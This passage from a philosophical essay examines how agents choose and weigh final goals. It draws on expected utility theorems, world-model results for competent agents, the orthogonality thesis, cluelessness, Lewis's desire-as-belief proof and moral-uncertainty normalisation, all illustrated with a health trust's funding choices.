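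Someone who is unsure what to aim at does not have to settle this dispute. Both sides assume that the agent wants money and disagree only about the probabilities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the theories in 1978, calculate both kinds of expected value from the same prior assessment of how desirable each outcome is.

### What representation theorems prove

Rationality could perhaps supply the utility function, since several famous theorems derive one from conditions that any rational agent arguably meets.

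John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of them in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory explains, has four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If B falls between A and C, the agent likes some mixture of A and C exactly as much as B (continuity). If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery (independence). An agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

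We can measure a trustee's utilities by asking what chance of screening, with the clinic otherwise, would be exactly as good as general practice for certain. A trustee who counts life-years says 2/3, because 70 is 2/3 of the way from 10 to 100. If the clinic has utility 0 and screening has utility 1, general practice therefore has utility 2/3. A trustee who counts years of pain ranks the clinic highest and screening lowest, and needs a 4/7 chance of the clinic, because 60 is 4/7 of the way from 20 to 90. Both trustees satisfy all four conditions, so the theorem provides a utility function for each. Each function describes preferences the trustee already had, so it cannot be a reason for having those preferences.

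Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The derived probabilities and utilities can still differ from the agent's actual attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory gives the example of a person who has seen a coin tossed many times and believes that the chance of heads is 40%, but who gets confused about betting and bets as though it were 60%. If these preferences defined probability, the person would count as maximising expected utility despite betting against their own evidence. The entry concludes that if decision theorists define probability and utility in this way, the principle of maximising expected utility requires only that preferences be coherent.

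Coherence rules out some combinations of preferences. A trustee who prefers screening to the clinic, the clinic to general practice and general practice to screening would pay a little for each swap and end up back at the start with less money. The trustee therefore has good reason to change a preference, and reversing any one of the three would remove the problem. But each reversal ranks a different programme first, and the threat of losing money gives no reason to choose one reversal over another.

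Some of the conditions are also disputed. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The economist Maurice Allais presented choices of this kind in the 1950s. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so these preferences violate independence, although the people who have them don't seem irrational.

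### Every policy maximises something

Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, and such a function is simple to construct. A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. Given any policy, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent has always acted as the policy prescribes and utility 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is then certain to get a utility of 1, the highest possible.

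If the trust funds whichever programme comes first in the alphabet, it serves neither longer lives nor less pain especially well, but it perfectly meets the goal of funding programmes in alphabetical order, with an expected utility of 1. The trustees could be sure of this figure without any medical knowledge, because the goal depends only on what they themselves do. Similarly, if an agent acts at random and its goal is to take only actions that it might have taken, every history scores 1. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, likewise observe that it may be possible to fit a utility function to a purely random policy.

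We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises some utility function unless we limit which functions are allowed. If utility has to equal the number of life-years added, alphabetical funding is no longer optimal, because it picks general practice, which adds 70, over screening, which adds 100 on average. If utility only has to rise with the number of life-years, a cautious trust might still do best with general practice, but burning the budget could never be optimal. Most of what people mean by calling an agent goal-directed comes from limits like these, which are judgements about which differences between outcomes are worth caring about and are not part of the expected utility formula.

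The construction also shows that neither the size nor the certainty of an expected utility indicates how worthwhile a goal is. For example, the trustees are already surer of the alphabet than any medical research programme could make them of gaining 100 life-years.

### What a competent agent has to know

Although coherence does not narrow an agent's choice of goals, understanding the world well enough might lead the agent to prefer some goals over others. Computer scientists have recently proved a series of theorems about how much an agent must know to be competent.

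Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent with a fixed utility function that faces the same decision in many altered versions of its environment. They assume that the agent knows how the environment has changed, that its decision does not affect the variables on which its utility depends, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. Suppose the agent makes the best decision after every local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Then, for almost all such problems, someone who knew the utility function could work out from the agent's decisions both the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible expected utility, the errors in the reconstruction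 grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak arrows.

The method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor declares each patient infected or not and wants only to be right. The doctor should say "infected" when the probability of infection is above a half. An experimenter infects each patient with probability q, and the doctor knows q. If a fraction p would have been infected anyway, the total probability is q + (1 − q)p. If a doctor who decides optimally starts saying "infected" when q reaches 3/8, we can infer that p is 0.2, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 1/2. If the doctor switches at a different q when the experimenter also vaccinates everyone, the doctor's decisions show that vaccination affects infection.

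In their later paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent must be able to pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem then guarantees that one can recover the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

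√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and a transition with probability 1/2, the error bound is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the probability can still be estimated from its behavior to within about 0.14 when n is 51. An agent that is even moderately good at long tasks must therefore have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

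The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which can keep a room warm just by comparing the temperature with a set point.

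Competence at every goal is a demanding assumption. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a theorem that requires only good average performance and allows the agent to act partly at random. The proof turns predictions into bets. If an outcome has a 90% chance, betting against it succeeds one-ninth as often as betting on it. An agent whose success rate on such bets is on average within 5% of the best possible can therefore bet the wrong way at most about 5.6% of the time. One can recover the effects of such an agent's actions from its choices, provided that those choices count as interventions, but one cannot in general recover the counterfactuals at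 the top of Pearl's hierarchy.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment. In that setting, varying the odds of the bets reveals an outcome's probability, whereas even odds reveal only whether it is more likely than not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the earlier theorem to partial observability, and shows that a less general agent, competent only at goals with two alternatives, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment.

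None of these theorems shows that causal knowledge determines a goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older lines of research. In the first, a planner finds a policy from a world model and a goal. In the second, an observer can often infer the goal from a policy and a world model, though only partly unless the agent has acted in several environments. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of the three items to find the third, so none of them can find the goal from the world model alone. Richens and Everitt also prove that a complete causal model is enough to find the best decisions for *any* utility function over its variables. If the trust had a model that included pain and was good enough to lengthen lives under a wide range of conditions, it could use the same model to reduce pain.

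That proviso matters because an agent with a fixed goal only needs to learn what affects that goal. A trust that cared only about longer lives could respond perfectly to every change in its town and never learn which treatments relieve pain, unless pain also shortened lives. Its knowledge would then make longer lives a much easier goal to pursue than relieving pain. But the trust would know more about longer lives because that was already its goal, so using this knowledge to justify the goal would be circular. Better causal knowledge does favour some instrumental goals, such as having money, which help with most final goals.

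### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extends the independence of knowledge and goals to possible minds in general. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A very intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

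Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. The thesis is very plausible on that definition, because a good search for the most effective plan works equally well for any goal. The world-model theorems support this by showing that the same model can be used for every goal.

The best objection is that intelligence includes more than this. A mind that can question its assumptions about physics can presumably question its assumption that sand is worth counting. If it found nothing to support that assumption, it might stop counting. A sufficiently intelligent mind might also discover facts about what is worth doing, and perhaps nobody could fully understand such facts without caring about them.

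Bostrom replies that if, as Hume thought, beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, then discovering moral facts would not be enough to change what a mind does. If Hume was wrong, a mind might still have standing desires strong enough to override whatever it discovered. Or it might plan very well but lack the ability to fully grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

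These replies protect the thesis by keeping it narrow. An objector can accept that a superb planner with absurd goals is possible and still deny, without contradicting the thesis, that it would be fully rational. The objector and the thesis's defenders would still disagree about whether an agent can have the ability to question assumptions in general without the ability to question its own goals. People often separate the two, and brilliant scientists have served terrible causes, though one can always say that they failed to reflect. The world-model theorems can't settle the matter, because they all take the agent's goals as given and none describes an agent that questions them.

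Even if every sufficiently intelligent mind questioned its goals, it could not choose new ones from causal knowledge alone. The sand-counter could have a perfect model of Boracay both before and after losing interest in sand. Any revision would have to come from reasoning about ends, and philosophers disagree about whether there is anything to discover by such reasoning.

### When nobody can work out the figure

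The examples so far have assumed that an agent with a goal can calculate the expected utility of each option. But the formula sums over all the outcomes that matter, and for most goals some of these are centuries away.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes how quickly such effects multiply. Helping an elderly woman across a road delays other travellers by a few seconds. Some of those travellers would have conceived a child that day, and the delay changes which child. Everything the child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the helpful act. Greaves calls our inability to foresee such effects simple cluelessness. She thinks it is harmless because there is no more reason to expect any given distant effect from helping than from walking on, so the possibilities cancel in the expected value calculation. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes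 that they do not cancel exactly, since helping makes it more likely that the two become friends. Friederich suggests a weaker test, that there is no reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when there are serious reasons to think one act would have better unforeseeable effects, serious reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that prevents children from dying of malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and this effect could be larger than the direct benefit to the children, but thoughtful people disagree about whether it is good or bad on balance.

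The trust could face the same problem with screening. Suppose its long-run effects on the town will either add 1,000 life-years or subtract 1,000, on top of the 100 that the trustees can foresee. If the probability of the good result is p, the expected utility of screening is 100 + 1,000(2p − 1) life-years, which is positive only when p is above 0.45. If reasonable people could defend any value of p from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected utility could be anywhere from −300 to +500. The trustees have agreed on a goal, and a perfect trial has confirmed the 100 life-years, but they still cannot say whether screening is better than doing nothing.

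Setting p to 0.5, the middle of the range, treats a dispute with real arguments on both sides as a coin toss. The long-run effects then vanish and screening scores 100 again, but a slightly different p would reverse the decision.

Greaves recommends choosing actions aimed at the long-term future from the start. Friederich argues that this doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because serious attempts to shape the distant future have especially unpredictable results and are liable to backfire. Friederich is more hopeful about near-term good. He distinguishes effects that depend on countless background details, like the identity of a child conceived after a traffic delay, from effects that would follow in a wide range of circumstances. When a distant effect depends on thousands of other accidents as much as on the act, it is arbitrary to single out the act as its cause. That seems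 right about the traffic delay, but it helps the trust less with population size, which screening might affect in almost any circumstances.

The trustees could get a usable figure by counting only the life-years that screening adds in its first ten years. That would change the goal they agreed on, which also counts life-years added later. They might defend the change by arguing that a local trust is responsible only for the people it treats now, or they might simply prefer a goal whose results they can forecast. They can use a causal model to work out how much more precise the ten-year figure would be, but not to decide whether the later years matter less.

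## What it means to be uncertain about a goal

The trustees agreed to aim at longer lives for a year, but they were still unsure of that goal. Suppose that at the end of the year they lean equally towards longer lives and less pain. They might call themselves uncertain, as they were about whether the hospital would hire a second surgeon. They could find out about the surgeon by waiting, but it is less clear what would count as finding out about the goal, or whether "uncertain" is the right word for people who care about two things.

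### Weights that can move

*Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, defines an agent as uncertain about its final goal, or "supergoal", if it spreads weight over several possible goals and some mechanism can redistribute that weight. Without the weights, the agent could not compare actions that rank differently under different goals. A short calculation shows why the definition also needs the mechanism.

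Suppose the candidate goals have utility functions U_1, U_2 and so on, with weights w_1, w_2 and so on that add up to 1. An agent that scores each action by its weighted average expected utility can do the sum in either order:

Σ_i w_i Σ_o P(o | do(a)) U_i(o) = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) [Σ_i w_i U_i(o)].

The expression in square brackets gives one number for each outcome, so it is itself a utility function. If the weights never change, an agent that is certain of this compound goal ranks all actions exactly as the uncertain agent does.

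With equal weights, general practice scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65, screening scores 60 and the clinic scores 50. A trust that is certain of its goal and values a life-year and a year of pain relief equally would get the same scores. (Both trusts assume that the two kinds of year are comparable, which is a separate problem.) Only the uncertain trust thinks it could be making a mistake, but if nothing could ever change its weights, that thought has no effect on what it funds, studies or postpones.

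The definition allows shifts in the weights that are not improvements. A trustee who favours longer lives on sunny days and pain relief on wet ones has weights and a mechanism for shifting them, but learns nothing about the goal from the weather. Uncertainty about a goal resembles uncertainty about a fact only if shifts in the weights are justified.

The calculation also assumes that each candidate goal is a utility function. *On Goal-Models* questions this for goals such as creating a great cathedral. An architect may keep moving towards an ideal without being able to say how far a given building falls short of it, or what chance of one cathedral would be worth a given chance of another. An agent uncertain between two such goals may therefore have no utilities to average.

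### What the answer would be worth

If somebody offers to tell the two trusts which goal is right, the answer is useful to the uncertain trust but not to the one with the compound goal. The uncertain trust thinks the two answers are equally likely. It will fund screening and score 100 if the answer is "longer lives", or fund the clinic and score 90 if the answer is "less pain". Its average score will be 95 instead of 65. Decision theorists call this difference of 30 the value of the information.

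This limits what the trustees should pay for the inquiry. If it used up a quarter of the budget and shrank every programme by a quarter, they would still expect about 71 and should go ahead. If it used up a third, they would expect about 63 and should fund general practice straight away.

By comparison, learning in advance whether the hospital will hire the surgeon is worth much less. At even weights, screening scores 72 with the surgeon and 24 without, so the trustees would fund screening if they learned the surgeon was coming and general practice, which scores 65, if not. Their expected score would be 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 65 = 70.25, a gain of only 5.25. If a trust in this position can make progress on its purpose, it gains more from an hour of that progress than from an hour of progress on its forecasts.

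Less reliable information is worth less, and some is worth nothing. General practice stays the best choice as long as the weight on longer lives is between 1/3 and 4/7. A source that identifies the right goal 80% of the time, whichever goal is right, would move the weight outside this range whatever it reported, and would raise the average score by 14 to 79. A source that is right 60% of the time would add only 1, because the trustees would change their choice only if it favoured longer lives. A source that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing because it would never change their choice.

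All these figures depend on the trustees being able to observe something that is more likely if one goal is right than if the other is. Without such an observation, they cannot obtain the gain of 30.

### Where the doubt comes from

Whether such an observation exists depends on what the trustees are unsure of. *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* lists more than a dozen possible sources of the feeling that our deepest goals are uncertain, and quite different things would change the weights in each case.

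Some of the doubt may be only about the means to a final goal. A trustee who is unsure whether to seek more scanners or more nurses may want both only because they lengthen lives. A causal study of how much each lengthens lives can then fully resolve the doubt.

People may also not know their own motives. The goal they profess may differ from the one they act on, and their past behaviour may conflict with what they find by introspection. A causal investigation can help, because motives are among the causes of what people do, but a record of past choices may fit several motives. If the trust has funded screening for twenty years, its trustees may have wanted patients to live longer, or they may have wanted patients to have less pain and wrongly believed that early treatment would spare them a great deal of it. According to the post, a mistaken expectation that persists long enough can look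 just like a different goal. Showing the trustees the correct figures and watching what they choose would help separate the two explanations.

Even a conclusive answer would only tell them what they have been aiming at. If they learned that they funded scanners because they liked seeing their names on the machines, they might well decide to stop.

Sometimes an agent is sure of a description but not of what the description refers to. The trust's founding deed might require the trustees to do "what the patients want". Suppose 60% of the people in the waiting room say they want longer lives, while 70% of those who have lived through a long and painful illness say they want less pain. A survey can establish both figures, and an experiment can measure how much people change their answers when they learn what such an illness is like, provided the way the trust asks does not produce the answers.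 This may remove most of the uncertainty, but the trustees still will not know whether the phrase refers to what patients say now or what they would say if they knew more. The post gives a stranger example, in which someone who wants as many paperclips as possible learns quantum mechanics and has to decide whether a paperclip in a superposition of states counts once or many times. Learning more physics would not settle this, because the original goal did not distinguish the two ways of counting.

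An agent may also be unsure what it will want later. The post mentions how people change when they gain status or have children, and how they discover some tastes only by trying things, as its author did with unfamiliar food and computer science. Causal models are well suited to predicting such changes. Suppose one study finds that most trustees who spend a month on a pain ward come to favour the clinic, and another finds that most trustees who spend a month as guests of a scanner manufacturer come to favour screening. The two predictions may be equally reliable. The trustees will probably treat the first change as learning and the second as corruption, but that distinction doesn't come from either study.

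Causal research helps much less when the doubt is about what is morally right. The programmes have the same effects whichever moral theory is right, so confirming those effects does not favour one theory over another. The trustees might change the weights they give the theories in response to an argument, a newly noticed implication or a case that one theory handles badly. Causal research can still bear on the moral question when the trustees already hold a view that connects that question to the facts, as they did when they learned that the extra years would be spent bedridden.

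Finally, there may be nothing to find out. People who make inconsistent choices, like those in Allais's experiments, may have no utility function, and the post suggests that weights over goals could be a clumsy way of approximating their behaviour. If the trustees vote for longer lives at 70% of their meetings and for less pain at the rest, depending on who speaks first, then "70% longer lives" describes how often they vote one way. An investigator who discovered the effect of the speaking order could predict the next vote, but the trustees could not use this to find out which goal was right. They would have to decide on a goal, and the calculation that put a value of 30 on the answer would not apply to them.

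It is easy to mistake one of these doubts for another, and doing so can waste money. Trustees can survey 10,000 patients to learn precisely what patients say they want, but the results won't help a trustee who wonders whether the patients' wishes should decide the matter.

### Wanting something and believing it good

Moral doubt would be easier to handle if wanting something were just believing that it is good. Then the trustees' inclination towards pain relief would be a belief, their weights would be ordinary probabilities, and any evidence about what is good would change what they wanted.

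David Lewis, the philosopher whose causal decision theory averages over dependency hypotheses, tried to refute a precise version of this idea. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) describes a department that has to hire either Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, or Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, if Meane got the job. An opponent of Hume may say that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that your wish to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a "cold" one that brings no pleasure or enthusiasm. The opponent can answer that this cold desire is nothing more than the belief, and Lewis set out to disprove that answer.

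*Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1996) gives a simpler proof, which *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) lays out step by step. Let A be the proposition that the pain clinic opens, and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that its opening would be good. For simplicity, goodness is all or nothing and desire runs from 0 to 1. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, V(A) = P(A°) for any rational agent, meaning that the strength of the agent's desire for A equals its confidence that A would be good. The proof is as follows.

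1. The value of A is the average value of the ways in which A might come true, weighted by their probabilities given A: V(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) u(w). Here w ranges over completely specified possible worlds, and the values u(w) stay fixed as the agent learns.
2. Suppose the agent learns A. A rational agent's new probabilities are its old ones conditional on A. The formula for V(A) used those already, so V(A) does not change.
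3. The thesis has to hold after the agent learns A as well as before, so V(A) must equal both P(A° | A) and P(A°). The clinic's opening and the goodness of its opening must therefore be probabilistically independent.
4. Even if they are independent to begin with, the agent can learn something that makes them dependent.

For step 4, imagine 100 equally likely possibilities:

| | Opening would be good | Opening would not be good |
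|---|---|---|
| Clinic opens | 30 | 20 |
| Clinic does not open | 30 | 20 |

The agent is 60% confident that the clinic's opening would be good, whether or not it opens, and wants it to open to degree 0.6. A trustworthy adviser then says that either the clinic will open or its opening would be good. This removes the 20 possibilities in the bottom right, where the clinic doesn't open and its opening would not be good. Opening would be good in 60 of the remaining 80, so the agent's confidence rises to 75%. But the value of the clinic's opening depends only on the top row, where the clinic opens. That row has not changed, so the desire stays at 0.6 and no longer matches the belief.

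The proof works whenever all four combinations have nonzero probability. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that claiming only that desire is close or proportional to belief would not help, because other news can produce large gaps in either direction. One could keep the thesis by rejecting the standard rule for learning from evidence, but Lewis thought it far more reasonable to reject the thesis.

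Graham Oddie, quoted in Campbell (2017), *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, describes the argument as "a massive problem for realism about value", which seems too strong, since no step of the proof concerns whether anything really is good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that A° could equally well mean "A would satisfy my considered desires", in which case the proof is just as much of a problem for people who think that value depends on what we want.

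### What it costs to keep the connection

Critics of Lewis's argument have tried to preserve some connection between desire and belief, and each attempt gives something up.

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaces the unconditional belief with a conditional one. As Campbell explains the proposal, a rational agent desires A to the degree that it would believe A good if it learned that A was true: V(A) = P(A° | A). In the example, both sides equal 0.6 before and after the adviser speaks. Lewis answered that this amounts to saying that all rational agents want the same objective good, a more ambitious doctrine than the one he had set out to refute. Campbell replies that each agent could have its own standard for a good outcome.

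Campbell also argues that Lewis's original thesis already implies something like Price's formula, so the table above was wrong. On that view, the probability of A° must always equal the probability of a good outcome given A. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition's probability can systematically equal a conditional probability. Campbell grants that Lewis could object on these grounds, but replies that the 1976 result is controversial. The defence therefore avoids the later impossibility proof only if the 1976 proof is unsound.

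In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest that the opponent of Hume adopt a version of causal decision theory. Learning that an action was taken can change its causal expected utility, so step 2 no longer holds. For example, learning that someone attends screening by choice suggests that they are health-conscious, so the trustees raise their estimate of that person's chance of survival with screening from 90% to 93%.

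Williams argues that this only delays the problem. If an agent is certain how everything it cares about depends on what it does, the two kinds of probability coincide for that agent, and Lewis's argument applies again. Better causal knowledge therefore doesn't solve the problem. One formulation of causal decision theory does block the argument, but Williams objects to it for other reasons.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the idea that desire should follow confidence with the idea that it should follow expected goodness, which also takes account of how good things would be. This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. It also fits the trust's case much better. The trustees are certain that general practice is not the best programme, because it comes second under both goals, but with even weights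 it has the highest expected goodness, at 65.

An example from Bradley and Stefánsson shows why confidence that a goal is good doesn't measure how strongly to desire it. Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so you cannot be much more certain that saving both would be good. Suppose your confidence is 90% for Ann and 95% for both. If desire equalled confidence, you would want both saved only slightly more than you wanted Ann saved. Most people would want it about twice as much. Similarly, trustees who are 99% sure that relieving mild headaches is good and 80% sure that preventing early deaths is good have no reason to put headache relief first.

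Williams notes that Broome's account links desire to beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes, whereas one might also want the simple belief that giving to a certain charity is good to motivate a person. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that Broome's thesis conflicts with three other reasonable conditions except in trivial cases. The account also needs figures for how good each outcome would be if a given moral theory were true. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that agents ask how much they would desire an option supposing that the theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. They would then weight these desires by how strongly they believe each theory.

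Hájek and Pettit question whether A° has to be the same proposition throughout. If "the clinic would be good" means "I approve of the clinic", it expresses different propositions for different people, and perhaps for one person before and after learning something. The adviser's news might then change which proposition A° is, and the equality could still hold. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any desire one can find a proposition that the agent believes to the same degree. The reply also makes disagreement hard to explain. If one trustee calls the clinic good and another denies it, each is reporting an attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are alike can take a difference in approval as a sign that somebody has gone wrong. They also apply the idea to "right", which many moral theorists already connect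 with what an agent expects to do the most good. That version is more plausible, but it relies on a separate account of goodness. The version about approval gives little help to a trustee who wants to know *whether* to approve of the clinic.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) separate facts from values by describing each possible world as a pair, a factual state and an evaluative state. They assume that the two states are probabilistically independent, so learning a pure fact never changes a pure belief about value. For factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter, the desire-as-belief thesis then holds whatever facts the agent learns. The adviser's statement is not a pure fact, because it combines a claim about the clinic's opening with a claim about its goodness.

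Bradley and List accept that an agent may see a connection between what is true and what is good, and they think such an agent should give up the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. In their example, someone who is bad at sprinting and good at the high jump would prefer a standard of athletic merit that favours jumpers, but might prefer one that favours sprinters on learning that they will sprint well. Bradley and Stefánsson reject the assumption even for ordinary desires. If desire measures how welcome news would be, it depends on what the agent already expects, since nobody is thrilled to hear that they will survive the day when they were already almost sure of it. They add that this partly reflects where one puts the zero of the scale, and that the agent's ranking of possible worlds need not change.

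Under this construction, causal research can change an agent's confidence in a goal only if the agent's beliefs about facts and values are not independent, and the size of the change depends on how they are connected. Suppose a trustee gives pain relief a 50% chance of being the right goal. The trustee thinks there is an 80% chance that most patients would choose pain relief if it is the right goal, and a 30% chance if it is not. A survey finds that most would choose it. The trustee's weight on pain relief rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. At that weight the clinic scores about 68 and general practice about 63, so the trustee switches to the clinic. A colleague who thinks the survey result is equally likely whichever goal is right will accept the same finding, stay at 50% and continue to support general practice. The two disagree about how likely patients are to choose pain relief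 under each assumption about the right goal, which the survey did not measure.

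## How candidate goals are weighed against each other

The trustee who switched to the clinic and the colleague who stayed with general practice each chose the programme with the highest weighted average score. This method needs a defence, since neither trustee thinks the right goal is a blend of the two candidate goals. It also needs an exchange rate between life-years and years of pain relief, which both trustees assumed was one to one.

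### Treating goals as hypotheses

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the method at length. They write about moral theories, but their rule applies to any final goals that an agent thinks might be right. Each theory gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The agent has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If the theories share a scale, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

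EC(a) = Σ_i C(T_i) CW_i(a).

Here C(T_i) is the credence in theory i, and CW_i(a) is how choiceworthy action a is if that theory is right. This is the expected utility formula with theories in place of outcomes.

Their main argument is that it would be arbitrary to handle moral uncertainty differently from other uncertainty. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been otherwise, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it is a 7. The same reasoning applies to moral truths, which, if there are any, also could not have been otherwise. People may also not know which kind of doubt they have. A diner might be certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person, and unable to tell whether she doubts what chickens experience or what being a person requires. If the two doubts called for different rules, she might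 have to put a lot of effort into finding out which one she had before she could decide what to order.

They also argue from cases, such as that of a doctor who has one dose of a drug and two patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She can give the human 50 units of welfare, give the chimpanzee 100, or split the dose and give each 49. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Her expected score is therefore 50 if she treats only one patient, whichever she chooses, and 73.5 if she splits the dose. She is certain that splitting is not the best option, but it seems sensible because each alternative risks a grave mistake.

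General practice has the same position among the trust's options. With one-to-one scales, it ranks first when the weight on longer lives is between 1/3 and 4/7. Screening ranks first above that range, and the clinic ranks first below it.

The philosopher Jacob Ross described the task as deciding which ethical theory to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming at whatever it recommends. The doctor is a counterexample, because neither theory she takes seriously recommends splitting the dose. Likewise, trustees who fund general practice have not adopted either goal. They can act on the rule while they are unsure, and a programme's high average is no reason for them to put more weight on one goal.

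### What a year of pain relief is worth

Suppose a trustee thinks that if less pain is the right goal, relieving a year of severe pain matters three times as much as adding a life-year would if longer lives were the right goal. At even weights, screening now scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, the clinic scores 140 and general practice scores 125. The clinic wins, although neither the programmes' effects nor anyone's credence in either goal has changed. General practice wins at even weights only if a year of pain relief counts for between 0.75 and 2 life-years.

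*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which considers the rule for artificial agents, illustrates the problem with one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second would get far too much weight. Converting the units would solve this if there were a correct rate, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not fix the unit of each utility function. It does not fix the zero point either, but this does not affect the choice, because moving the zero point adds the same amount to every option.

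Even similar theories may have no obvious exchange rate between their units of value. Utilitarians count a year of good life equally whoever gets it, while prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off. Both think that saving two people in identical positions is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that matching the theories on this judgment gives different rates for different people. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a patient aged 16, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For a patient aged 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

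### Giving every goal an equal say

If there is no correct rate, the trustees could choose one that seems fair. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. If the goal is longer lives, screening scores 1, general practice 2/3 and the clinic 0. If the goal is less pain, the clinic scores 1, general practice 4/7 and screening 0. With even weights, general practice scores highest, at about 0.62. Measuring pain in months would not change these scores.

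Now somebody adds a programme to the agenda that would shorten lives by a total of 900 years and relieve 20 years of pain. Nobody would fund it, because it is the worst option for longer lives and joint worst for pain relief. But it widens the range for longer lives from 90 years to 1,000. On the new scale, screening scores 1, general practice 0.97 and the clinic 0.91, so the trustees' concern for longer lives hardly affects the choice among them, and the clinic now ranks first.

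Another reason MacAskill and colleagues reject range normalisation is that it ignores everything between the best and worst options. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory that sorts all acts into permitted and forbidden, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If normalisation makes the two theories' ranges over all possible options equal, one forbidden lie counts as much as those ten billion lives, and this person should not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

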